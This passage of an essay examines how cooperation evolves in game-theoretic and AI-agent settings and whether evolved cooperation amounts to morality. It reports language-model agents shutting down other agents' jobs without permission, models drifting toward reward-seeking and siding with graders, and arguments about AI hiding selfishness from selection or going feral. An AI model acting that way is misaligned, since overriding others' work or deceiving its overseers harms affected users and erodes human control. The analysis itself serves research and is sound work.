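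If Bob moves first and keeps his money by mistake, Alice's decision to keep hers means something different. A Bayesian Reciprocator in her place would have concluded that Bob was selfish and refused to help him. Her refusal therefore raises Bob's belief that she is like him to 66%, and he gives next time. Two Tit for Tat players would have kept retaliating.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in a "Game Generator" that produces a new decision every time. A randomly chosen player may pay some amount to give a larger amount to somebody else, or do nothing. There are two or three players, and the number of options, the costs and the benefits all vary. The options are unnamed and appear in random order. Tit for Tat and its relatives can't be expressed in this setting, because no option is labelled "cooperate" for them to copy.

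The evolving population had ten players, each selfish, altruistic or a Bayesian Reciprocator. At an error rate of 2.5%, selfish players prevailed when each pair met for fewer than three decisions, and Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type with three or more. With nine decisions per pair, Bayesian Reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players until the error rate reached about 30%.

The same agent, unmodified, also cooperated when no two players met twice but others could watch. It tolerated more than 20% of actions going wrong, but selfish players took over once observers misread 7.5% of what they saw. Misreading does more damage because observers then form different opinions of the same player, while each assumes the others saw what it saw.

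In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the older strategies can compete, the Bayesian Reciprocator outdid them at nearly every setting tested. Without it, the leading cooperative strategy was Win-Stay, Lose-Shift when players moved at the same time and Forgiver (CDCC) when they took turns. When it was included, it led in both versions without any adjustment. Cooperation among the older strategies broke down once the error rate passed 10%, while the new agent could withstand two to three times as many errors.

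This is good evidence that cooperation can survive a change of payoffs, options and timing if the agent carries an aim from game to game instead of a list of replies. But the Game Generator still gives the agent a lot of help. It provides the payoffs of every option, and some player can always give more than they lose. The agent also starts with a list of exactly the types of player in the tournament, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would fail against unfamiliar types because it was fitted to old opponents.

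The researchers also wrote the formula themselves rather than evolving it. They call the agent a parochial cooperator because it gives weight to others' payoffs only to the extent that it believes they share its formula. Once it is sure that another player is an unconditional altruist, it gives that player's payoff no weight, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator did.

### Spatial worlds and unfamiliar partners

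In the Game Generator, an agent is told how each option affects everyone. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced games without this information, which they called sequential social dilemmas. Their agents, controlled by neural networks, moved around a small grid and learned by trial and error from what they could see. In one game, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. In another, two wolves hunted prey, and a capture brought a larger reward if both were close by.

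The researchers had to classify an agent's whole way of playing, for example by how often it fired the beam, because no single step in these games is a defection. The agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce. Larger networks made them more aggressive when gathering apples but more cooperative when hunting as wolves, probably because the harder skill is aiming in the first game and hunting together in the second. Cooperating and defecting are equally easy in a payoff table, so a simulation based on one can't capture failures to cooperate that come from a lack of skill.

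Leibo's group followed this in 2021 with Melting Pot, a set of tests that keeps the agents' world the same but changes their partners. Developers train their agents in a world, and the testers then place them among other agents that the developers never had access to. The score is the average reward of the developers' agents. A fall in the score therefore suggests that their strategy was fitted to their training partners. By contrast, the strategies that Harper and colleagues bred won their tournaments against mostly familiar opponents.

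A 2023 contest built on Melting Pot drew more than 600 submissions from over 100 teams, and several beat the organisers' baselines. Entrants knew the worlds in advance, so only the partners were new. Agents were scored on reward, so an agent could raise its score by exploiting a generous stranger. A 2024 contest used Concordia, a related platform where language-model agents negotiate and act in written scenarios. Its organisers found that the entries fell far short of what reliable cooperation would need, especially where agents had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

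### Personal agents sharing a resource

The tests furthest from the prisoner's dilemma use ordinary office work. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had language-model agents do tasks for different users who all needed the same limited resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team of agents, one per user, that could message one another. They chose requests that current models can handle one at a time, so that a gap in performance between the two would reflect a failure to coordinate.

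In one environment, agents acting for researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, the merge queue, agents acting for programmers had to get fixes into a shared codebase before a deadline. In a third, the clinic, agents acting for urgent patients had to find places in a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. The table shows the results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

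| Environment | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| **Merge queue** | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| **Clinic** | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In a fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip for which one user had made a particular request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

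These agents had not evolved or been trained in a game, so this is not a direct test of whether such training transfers. It does show why agents that are willing to cooperate can still get poor results. Very few of the failures resembled defection in the prisoner's dilemma. With the shared budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the merge queue, teams seldom put the most valuable fixes first. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid displacing a routine appointment, which was considerate to the routine patient at the urgent patient's expense.

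The personal assistants failed for an even simpler reason. In at least 94% of cases, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see the message when it placed the order in only 47–67% of cases. It honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it could see the message and 19–36% of the time when it could not.

The remedies help identify the failure. Telling the clinic's agents to insist on a same-day booking, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call raised the teams to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators. Adding a team leader told to rank jobs by value lifted the budget-sharing teams of four and eight above the coordinator, but not the teams of sixteen. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed meal and trip bookings and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of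 Opus 5's reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the block.

If a few sentences of procedure or a software change can repair the result, the agents probably failed because they had no workable way to cooperate, not because the payoffs for cooperating were low. But each remedy was specific to its environment, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train cooperation once and use it everywhere.

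When agents shared a budget, GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other agents' jobs without permission between four and seven times per episode, while Opus 5's agents never did. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them. This doesn't prove that the takeovers caused the higher scores, but it suggests that respecting other agents' jobs can lower a group's total. Developers who selected agents on that total might therefore select against agents that respect others' jobs.

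### What varied training favours

An obvious response to all these failures is to train agents in many games instead of one. An agent that has to do well in all of them can't rely on the quirks of a single payoff table or panel of opponents.

If training reinforces successful behaviour 1,000 times in a single game, a trick that works only in that game and a policy that works in any game could both be reinforced every time. If the same 1,000 reinforcements are spread evenly over ten games, a trick that works in only one game is reinforced at most 100 times, while the general policy can still be reinforced all 1,000 times. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that widely applicable patterns of thought in AI models may outcompete narrower ones because training reinforces them in more circumstances.

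Caring about the other players is one policy that applies widely, but an agent can also work out what the scoring rewards in each new setting and do that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it was at the start.

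In a game whose points match what people want, a reward-seeker and a real cooperator behave the same way. They behave differently when the points no longer match what people want, which is the situation where carry-over matters.

Evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of o3 from later in its training sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Two models with different training are too few to show how general the effect is.

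Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide a cleaner example of training that spreads something nobody asked for. They show that a trait's change in a training step follows an equation that George Price, who also helped to introduce evolutionary stability, devised for natural selection. If a given answer always shows the trait to the same degree, the equation is

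change in the trait's average level = covariance of the trait with reinforcement.

Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait, and a training step makes each of those 10% more likely and every other answer 10% less likely. The covariance between having the trait and the relative change in likelihood is 0.05, so the trait's share rises by 5 percentage points, from 50% to 55%. The increase is the same whether the reward was given for the trait itself or for something the trait tends to accompany.

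In one experiment, a small language model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. They had adapted to a partner who was usually worth trusting, as a strategy evolved among reciprocators may also do, and they kept following hints when the partner changed.

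Training agents on more games will help only if the games differ in which actions they reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes selection among AI agents with a single quantity, how often the environment rewards each action in each situation. In a designed sandbox that always rewards completing the task, the frequency for that action is 1 even in situations where a human judge would have wanted the agent to stop. Selecting agents for success in such a sandbox puts no pressure on them to distinguish those situations from the rest, and adding more sandboxes of the same kind would not change this.

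## Parties who cannot reciprocate

An agent selected for points learns to treat others well only if doing so raises its own score, however varied its training games are. Many of the beings people think they should help, such as newborn babies, people with severe brain injuries and wild animals, have little or no effect on that score because they can neither repay help nor retaliate when someone refuses it. If cooperation persists because others repay it, selection does not favor helping those who cannot.

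### What helping the unable does to a score

Suppose two strategies treat every partner who can repay in exactly the same way. The "helper" also gives up 1 point to help each partner who cannot repay, and its rival gives such partners nothing. If a tenth of all encounters are with them, the helper averages 0.1 points less per encounter. With x as the helpers' share of the population, the replicator equation is

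dx/dt = −0.1x(1 − x),

so helpers decline from any mixed starting point. A population that begins with 90% helpers has only 10% after about 44 units of time. The recipients' gain does not appear in the equation, so helpers would disappear just as fast if every point they gave up saved a life. The rule for direct reciprocity, w > c/b, gives the same answer. The chance of repayment is zero, and no benefit is large enough to make up for that.

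Relatives are a partial exception, because they may carry the helper's own strategy. Nowak gives Hamilton's rule, under which helping relatives can evolve only if relatedness exceeds c/b. Relatedness is one half between parent and child, so a parent who gives up 1 point has a net gain if the child gains more than 2. But these points stand for reproductive success, so the rule gives no weight to care that greatly improves the life of a child who will never have children.

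### Hume, Gauthier and their critics

David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century, in a passage that Sugden (2019) discusses in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*. Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own no property. The stronger party decides who counts as helpless, and it has an interest in deciding that others do. Hume added that Europeans had been tempted to see the native peoples of the Americas this way, and had often thrown off justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

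Sugden argues that Hume did give the weak moral protection. Hume explained justice, meaning the rules of property and promising, through mutual interest. He attributed the duties to look after one's children and relieve the destitute to natural sympathy, and he did not regard these duties as weaker. However, selecting strategies only for points can produce such sympathy only if it also earns points.

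Gauthier based morality on self-interest and accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities therefore fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Van Schoelandt (2022) recounts in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* that Gauthier told readers whose intuitions conflicted with this conclusion to ask what weight an intuition could have if morality belongs to rational choice.

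Critics took the exclusions as evidence against the theory. Brian Barry pointed to future generations, whom people alive today can harm without fear of reprisal. Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) used disability and the treatment of animals as two of its three test cases for social contract theories. In 1990 Allen Buchanan objected to basing people's rights on their capacity to contribute, partly because that capacity depends on how a society organises its cooperation.

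*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) illustrates Buchanan's point with the example of a person who cannot walk, who is disabled in a society full of stairs but much less so in one with ramps. On a theory of mutual advantage, people who can climb the stairs would build ramps only if they expected to gain more from the extra contributors than the ramps cost.

### Reputation

A helper might get its point back from bystanders. Suppose a bystander who is able to help learns, with probability q, how a player treated someone who cannot reciprocate. The bystander then gives 3 points' worth of help to a player who helped, but not to one who refused. A helper comes out ahead if 3q > 1, so bystanders must find out more than a third of the time. If they find out half the time, the helper's disadvantage of 0.1 becomes an advantage of 0.1 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.05 points per encounter.

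Bystanders have a less clear reason to care how a player treats the unable. Both strategies in this example treat able partners identically, so a bystander cannot use a player's kindness to the unable to predict how that player will treat them. If only a share y of bystanders care, the condition becomes 3qy > 1. When bystanders find out half the time (q = 1/2), more than two thirds of them have to care. A norm of helping the weak can therefore sustain itself once it is common, but a few people cannot start it this way.

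Enforcing the norm is easy, since a bystander who refuses to help an offender also keeps what they would have given up to help. But bystanders could just as easily enforce a wasteful norm, such as by rewarding people for burning a sack of grain at harvest. This kind of protection depends entirely on what bystanders happen to value, and it stops when nobody is watching.

### Uncertainty

Uncertainty about who can reciprocate can protect those who cannot, even without a third party, because a player who refuses everyone who looks helpless may lose some good partners. If a partner who can reciprocate returns 3 points, helping those who look helpless is worthwhile when more than a third of them can reciprocate. Checking every partner may also take effort, and if it lowered a player's score by more than 0.1 points per encounter, the player would do better to help everybody. Universal helpers survived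 all four of Zhou and colleagues' runs with hidden moral types, perhaps for a similar reason.

Eriksson replies that it is usually easy to tell who is permanently and severely disabled. It is even easier to tell that a hen will not return a favour.

Anyone may fall ill, so able people also have a selfish reason to support a scheme that looks after members who do. This is a good argument for insurance, but it does not apply to someone disabled from birth, because the others know about the disability before they agree on the terms. It does not apply to animals either, because able people do not expect to become animals.

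### Guardians

A parent may return a favour done to a child, so the helper is in effect dealing with a partner who can reciprocate. If guardians return 3 points, helping parties who cannot reciprocate yields a net gain on average when more than a third of them have a guardian who will do so. But a player who can see who has a guardian does better by helping only those who have one.

Eriksson sees a problem with the idea that vulnerable people have moral standing because able people love them. Most parents love their disabled children, but parents die, and not everyone finds a friend or partner to take their place. Eriksson also considers the suggestion that vulnerable people contribute by giving love and care to those who support them. But someone whose life depends on making another person feel loved cannot leave if that person abuses them.

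Guardianship by definition depends on a third party. Pets have owners who may act for them, but most wild animals have no one to do so, and few people feel personally attached to anyone who will be born 300 years from now.

### Mutual aid with members who cannot contribute

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, tried to show that a society based on mutual advantage could protect people who cannot contribute as part of its ordinary rules. He argued that the objection assumes a "Contribution Requirement", under which only people who can and do contribute may share the benefits of cooperation. He said a theory of mutual advantage does not need that requirement.

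Sugden's Mutual Aid Game is a simple model of how a group could support members who cannot reciprocate. It is based on working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, where workmates held a collection for anyone too ill to work. In each period one randomly chosen member is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. Members who refuse to contribute for someone in good standing lose their own good standing, and they get nothing if they fall sick before making their next required contribution. The group can include members who can never contribute by treating them as always in good standing.

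Suppose there are twenty members, two of whom can never contribute. Each contribution takes 1 point from the giver and is worth 3 to the recipient, so an able member who falls sick receives 17 × 3 = 51. The averages for an able member are:

| Rule | Received per period | Paid per period | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No collections** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Collections for everyone** | 2.55 | 0.95 | 1.60 |
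| **Collections for able members only** | 2.55 | 0.85 | 1.70 |

Under the second rule, a member who refuses to contribute for one of the two saves 1 point. The member then has a one-in-twenty chance of being the next to fall sick and missing out on 51 points, an expected loss of 2.55 if there is another period. When the chance of another period is above about 39%, refusing therefore lowers the member's expected score, so aiding people who can never return the aid is an equilibrium.

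Vanderschraaf's own model, the Provider-Recipient game, works on the same principle. Eriksson describes the version in Vanderschraaf's 2019 book *Strategic Justice*. In each round, members meet in pairs, and a provider decides how to divide a good. An active recipient can reject the offer and destroy the good, as in the ultimatum game, while an inactive recipient can do nothing. A provider who offers less than half to an "innocent" recipient becomes "guilty". From then on, other providers offer that member nothing, and active recipients reject all of that member's offers.

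Everyone in the model is sometimes inactive, so able members can do better by sharing with all recipients than by sharing only with active ones. Vanderschraaf considers a member whose partner is inactive every time that member is the provider. Even this member gains from equal sharing if they are themselves inactive more than about 29% of the time.

Eriksson objects that this leaves out a third rule, sharing with people who are temporarily inactive but excluding those who are permanently inactive. In the mutual aid example, able members gain 0.1 points per period by switching to that rule. The helper lost the same amount at the start, because a tenth of the members can never contribute. Punishment could uphold either rule, so the model does not explain why self-interested members would enforce the more generous one. If groups competed, those that excluded their weakest members would have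 a small advantage.

Some writers try to avoid the problem by counting more things as contributions, such as obeying the law. Eriksson answers that self-interested people would reward somebody for obeying the law only if that person could do real damage by breaking it. This is the same condition as Hume's, since the creatures Hume imagined could do no damage.

The importance of the objection depends on what the model is used to prove. Van Schoelandt separates three complaints: that a theory of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. One working example is enough to answer the first. On the second, Van Schoelandt concedes that no guarantee is available but argues that critics should not demand one. Answering the third requires research into the conditions that make inclusion likely.

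Sugden agrees with Eriksson that able people gain nothing from the vulnerable. He notes that two farmers who help each other with the harvest would never strike such a deal with someone unable to work. But he suggests that an existing practice of mutual aid might grow to include the vulnerable, because it is a small mental step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Members may also feel that it would be inhumane to turn away a colleague who cannot pay. Once they adopt the wider rule, it is in their self-interest to keep following it.

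This account is more plausible than one based on self-interest alone. Sympathy or habit selects the rule, and reciprocity among those who can reciprocate maintains it, so the vulnerable still depend on third parties. A simulation that selects only for points provides the reciprocity but not the sympathy or habit.

The model also places no limit on whom a group might protect. Vanderschraaf concluded that, without a Contribution Requirement, a society of mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. He thought the real danger for the theory was including too many parties.

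### When humans have little to offer

In the cases so far, people are the stronger party. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) considers the case where AI systems are stronger. He argues that reciprocity between people and AI systems makes sense only while people can benefit the systems. Systems far more capable than any human would gain little from working with us, although they might well cooperate with one another. He compares our position to that of ravens, with which people rarely cooperate.

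Hendrycks does not expect kinship or group selection to protect humans either. AI systems would be much more closely related to each other than to us. He states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, but the correct version supports his conclusion. A group of AI systems would also do better without human members unless those members added something. He does not trust very intelligent systems to become moral by reasoning, since that would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans and that the systems choose to act on. He puts more hope in incentives, artificial consciences and institutions that let cooperators band together against exploiters.

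In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) deny that AI systems are evolving under the blind selection that produces selfish animals. People decide which systems to develop, release and discontinue, which makes the process more like domestication. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that reciprocity would protect us.

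In terms of the example, a dog that gives up 0.1 points per encounter for its owner does very well if the owner chooses which dogs have puppies. People can likewise repay and retaliate against AI systems as long as they control which ones get copied, even if the systems surpass them at everything else. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, because breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They agree with Hendrycks that systems which "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources, could be gravely dangerous.

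An AI system that understood the selection criteria might hide its selfishness to pass. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish. For natural selection to be the cause of that selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the designers reacting. This defends their claim about natural selection, but they accept that it does not rule out a catastrophe through some other kind of deception.

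They also argue that commercial competition need not favour selfish systems, since aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. But airline passengers can switch airlines after a crash. In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents only for the length of their answers, customers could not reward right answers or punish wrong ones, and accuracy collapsed. Having people set the payment rule did not protect the customers.

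In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, they recommend that the reproduction of AI systems remain under complete, centralised human control.

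Boudry takes the evolutionary argument more seriously than the common claim that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay for Quillette, he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature. In a commentary on *Evolvable AI*, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the paper overstated how close that threat is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The two sides disagree about how soon people might lose control of AI reproduction, and neither relies on reciprocity to protect people afterwards.

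## Whether evolved cooperation counts as morality

A strategy that gives nothing to those who cannot repay it seems a poor candidate for morality. Philosophers also disagree about whether its treatment of partners who can repay counts as moral. Tit for Tat is a good test case for their answers because its whole rule is visible and it needs to remember only the other player's last move.

*A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a group's morality is whatever its members treat as morally significant. In the normative sense, morality is the set of norms that any moral agent would endorse under the right conditions. A simulation might help explain how people came to have a morality in the descriptive sense without showing that it is a good one.

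### Morality as a solution to problems of cooperation

*Morality as Natural History* (Curry, 2004) gives the account most favourable to Tit for Tat. David Hume held that morality consists of human passions, such as sympathy, that aim at the common good. In Curry's Darwinian update, a value is the goal of an adaptation, and moral values are the goals of adaptations for cooperation. Curry lists four kinds of cooperation: helping kin, coordinating to mutual advantage, reciprocating, and resolving conflicts. Tit for Tat is a standard example of reciprocity. If a strategy bred by a genetic algorithm can count as an adaptation, Curry's account gives some reason to call it moral.

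Danielson also judged players by what their programs did, without requiring them to feel anything, but he denied that Tit for Tat is moral, since it benefits from cooperating. For Curry, the function of a moral trait is to serve the common good, and it may benefit its owner too, whereas Danielson thought morality has to restrain the pursuit of one's own advantage.

Danielson's reason explains why Tit for Tat succeeds, but not how it chooses its moves. Tit for Tat returns a partner's cooperation even in a round that everyone knows is the last, and it cooperates with a stranger it will meet only once. Selection would favour a different strategy in both situations, but Tit for Tat's rule does not calculate future gains.

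A harder problem for the functional view is whose good counts as the common good. Suppose two shops agree to keep their prices high, where undercutting counts as defection and their weekly profits match the standard payoffs. If both play Tit for Tat, they will keep prices high and together earn 6 a week, instead of the 2 they would earn if they undercut each other. But suppose their customers are 6 worse off than they would be under competition. The shops have then solved their cooperation problem at their customers' expense.

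Curry can reply that moral goals differ from other natural goals by serving the common good of society, so a price-fixing agreement isn't moral. But Tit for Tat has no information about customers, and by this standard the same program making the same moves would be moral in one market and not in another.

### Helping, wanting to help and judging that one ought to

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson separated two meanings of "altruism". Evolutionary altruism is behavior that lowers the altruist's own reproductive fitness and raises that of others. Psychological altruism is wanting another's good for its own sake. A bee that dies defending its hive can be an evolutionary altruist without wanting anything for anyone. A parent may care about a child entirely for the child's sake, even though looking after the child leaves the parent with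 more surviving offspring.

Whether Tit for Tat is an evolutionary altruist depends on its partner. Against a constant defector in the ten-round game, it scores 1 point less than it would by defecting throughout, and its opponent scores 4 more. Against another Tit for Tat player, it makes no sacrifice, because defecting throughout would earn it less. Psychologically, it is neither an altruist nor an egoist, because its rule doesn't take either player's score into account.

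Even a real desire to help is not a moral judgment, since people often help their friends without thinking that they are obliged to. According to a review of Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Joyce thinks moral judgments have several features that mere helping lacks. They concern relations between people, go together with emotions such as guilt, and assert that something is so as well as expressing attitudes. They also have "practical clout", a combination of authority and inescapability, so nobody can opt out of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* similarly treats "normative guidance", the ability to be motivated by judgments about how people ought to act, as the basic capacity that needs explaining.

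Tit for Tat resembles moral judgment only in that its rule concerns how to treat another player. It keeps no record of its own moves, so if it defects by accident while its partner cooperates, it cooperates in the next round, just as it would have without the accident. Nothing in the program could function as guilt, whereas Han and Pereira's guilty agents at least count their own offences. Joyce accepts that the concept of morality is somewhat indeterminate and that a moral judgment need not have every feature on the list. That could help a more elaborate agent qualify, but Tit for Tat makes no judgments at all.

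### Conduct without a sense of justice

Skyrms suggested that the cake-dividing model might begin to explain the origin of our concept of justice. Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, replied that it explains only conduct. Suppose a greedy mutant appears in a population where everyone demands half. Selection removes the mutant, but nothing in the model gives the others a reason to resent it, or to see it as different from anyone else whose interests conflict with theirs. Kitcher thought it important to show that fair conduct can survive selection, but he denied that this explains the concepts and principles people use to judge such conduct. According to D'Arms and colleagues, Allan Gibbard had argued in 1982 that evolutionary explanations should focus on the sentiments surrounding justice.

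D'Arms (2000) raised a related objection in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* On one plausible conception, morality essentially involves sanctions, and D'Arms found that Skyrms's model did not meet the requirements of that conception. According to Volkov, D'Arms also argued that guilt would be unnecessary if the model were complete, because people who demanded too much would notice that they were losing out and stop.

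Tit for Tat answers a defection with a defection, which looks like a sanction, but it does not distinguish a wrong from a response to one. Suppose Alice and Bob play Tit for Tat for ten rounds and Alice defects by accident in round 2. They then retaliate in turn until the end, and Alice finishes with 28 points and Bob with 23. Someone with a sense of justice would see that Bob was responding to a wrong and would not punish him for it.

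Players can distinguish a wrong from a justified response if they keep track of who is in good standing, as members do in Sugden's Mutual Aid Game. Alice loses her good standing in round 2. She cooperates in round 3 while Bob defects, which restores her standing, and she does not retaliate. Both cooperate from round 4 on and finish with 29 points each. This distinction, which is part of what Kitcher found missing, therefore changes the moves players make.

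J. McKenzie Alexander, who had built spatial models of fairness, doubted that any such addition would be enough. According to Volkov, Alexander argues in *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (2007) that a model can still be read as describing only behaviour, however many parameters a programmer adds and labels "guilt" or "punishment". Volkov illustrates this with imaginary people whom the models would describe as well as they describe us. These people recite their rules every morning, remind themselves that following the rules benefits them, and punish cheats without any moral motive.

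### Skyrms's answer and a model of anger

In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) defended the replicator equation as a model of cultural change through imitation and argued that the bargaining game is at least as important as the prisoner's dilemma for a theory of the social contract. These points support the choice of model, but the model still lacks resentment and guilt.

Harms and Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution of Moral Norms*, divide the explanation of moral norms into three stages: how conduct that fits a norm evolves, how people come to enforce the norm, and how moral language acquires its meaning. They observe that modellers have mostly studied the first stage and philosophical critics the last. Skyrms (2017), in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, includes enforcement in the definition of norms as conventions backed by sanctions. Tit for Tat reaches the second stage in a limited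 way, since Harms and Skyrms count retaliation in repeated games as a form of punishment.

Their account of the third stage starts from a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and shows a red or blue signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both earn a point if the act suits the state. The colours mean nothing at first. Suppose a share x of the population uses red for the first state and blue for the second, and everyone else does the reverse. Members of the first group always succeed with each other and always fail with the rest, so they average x points while the others average 1 − x, and the more common code spreads until everyone uses it.

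Once everyone shares a code, a signal such as red both indicates a state and prompts the receiver to act. A vervet monkey's alarm call does both, since it indicates the kind of predator and prompts the right escape. Harms and Skyrms suggest that early humans may have had a similar signal for cheating, which set off punishment by the community, and that people later internalised it. The force of a moral judgment would then be the feeling of believing such a signal.

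They call this only a beginning, but it does address Joyce's point about authority. They also hope it avoids relativism, but there it is less successful. The internal signal is "true" whenever somebody breaks the established convention, so among the farmers who each burned a sack of grain, it would mark anyone who sensibly refused as a wrongdoer.

Volkov answers Alexander by arguing that morality depends on what motivates an agent instead of which move it makes. Volkov uses "emotionist" theories, which hold that moral concepts essentially involve emotions. Psychologists often define an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines a person to do, and a program can represent both. In Volkov's model, 200 agents on a network play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Some agents have a trait that works like anger. They suffer distress when another player defects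 against them, and if they had cooperated, they may punish the defector and gain satisfaction from it.

In one version, distress subtracts 1 point, punishing subtracts 0.5 and satisfaction adds 2, while the punished player loses 2. A cooperator with the trait who punishes a defector gets 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 2 = 1.5 points, compared with 0 for not punishing. The defector gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. An agent can have this trait and still defect. Volkov therefore counts a population of angry cooperators and angry defectors as moral in the emotionist sense, but not a population that includes cooperators without the trait. Tit for Tat fails this test because its rule fixes each move, so it has no motive that could conflict with how it acts.

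Volkov calls the model a proof of concept, far too simple as an account of anger. The model also makes it too easy for anger to evolve. Agents adopt the trait when neighbours who have it earn more, and the satisfaction of punishing appears to count towards those earnings. Punishers in the public goods models received no such bonus, which is why their survival was hard to explain. Volkov concedes that no model of this kind explains how anger feels and that a critic can always reinterpret the agent as an unfeeling mimic, but thinks this reading becomes less natural as the mechanism becomes more detailed.

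### Which stable outcome is the moral one

An agent with motives and judgments could still follow a terrible norm. Allchin (2009) warns that biologists cannot identify moral behaviour without some working concept of right and wrong. In a simulation, the researcher supplies that concept by naming a move "cooperate" or a strategy "fair". Selection can stabilise Tit for Tat, but also constant defection, spiteful refusals and harmful customs enforced by fines.

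Binmore (2006) argues in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* that the repeated game our prehuman ancestors played had infinitely many efficient equilibria, and that fairness norms evolved as a device for selecting one. This may explain why a society has its particular fairness norm. But different societies can select different outcomes, and Harms and Skyrms cite studies of small-scale societies that found all kinds of behaviour in the ultimatum game. The theory does not show which of these societies, if any, divides things correctly.

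A population of Tit for Tat players is better for everybody than a population of defectors, but preferring it on those grounds requires a standard from outside the game. Selection depends only on how well strategies do relative to others in the same population, and it can keep everyone defecting indefinitely.

That standard is uncontroversial when everyone gains. But one rule might give all ten members of a group 3 points each, while another gives nine members 4 points each and nothing to the tenth, who cannot retaliate. The second rule has the higher total, 36 points to 30. Someone has to decide whether the total matters more than the worst-off member's share, because that can't be determined from the scores.

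Ranking outcomes by robustness does not solve this problem, even though a simulation can measure how well a population resists newcomers. The ranking gives the wrong answer even in the simplest case, because constant defection resists any single newcomer under a wider range of conditions than Tit for Tat does. One could require an outcome to be both robust and good for everyone, but the moral judgment would then come from the second requirement.

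These answers concede the point against anyone who thinks that a rule is moral because it evolved. They weaken Curry's position less, because Curry argues that good goals are natural, not that all natural goals are good. Curry's standard, the common good, comes from outside the game but is still natural, since on the Humean view it reflects passions that humans evolved to have. This position is coherent, but it gives no reason to expect the same standard in an agent that evolved to score points and has none of those passions.

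### Tit for Tat as a precursor

Someone who denies that Tit for Tat is moral can still regard it as a step towards morality. Whether our ancestors took a similar step is a historical question, and Kitcher's more serious objection to Skyrms applies here. In the games, the players are equally powerful and already follow the rules. Kitcher asked why a stronger animal would accept half of something it could take whole, and who would act as the referee and confiscate the cake when the players demand too much.

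Kitcher thought alliances came before bargaining. Suppose three animals have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. The strongest can take food from either of the others, but the two weaker animals have a combined strength of 7 and can take it back together. A weak animal's prospects depend on which others will join it, and onlookers judge potential allies by how they behave. Retaliating alone, as Tit for Tat does, would achieve little against a much stronger opponent. If Kitcher is right, reciprocity between equals may have evolved only after other social arrangements had made the players more equal.

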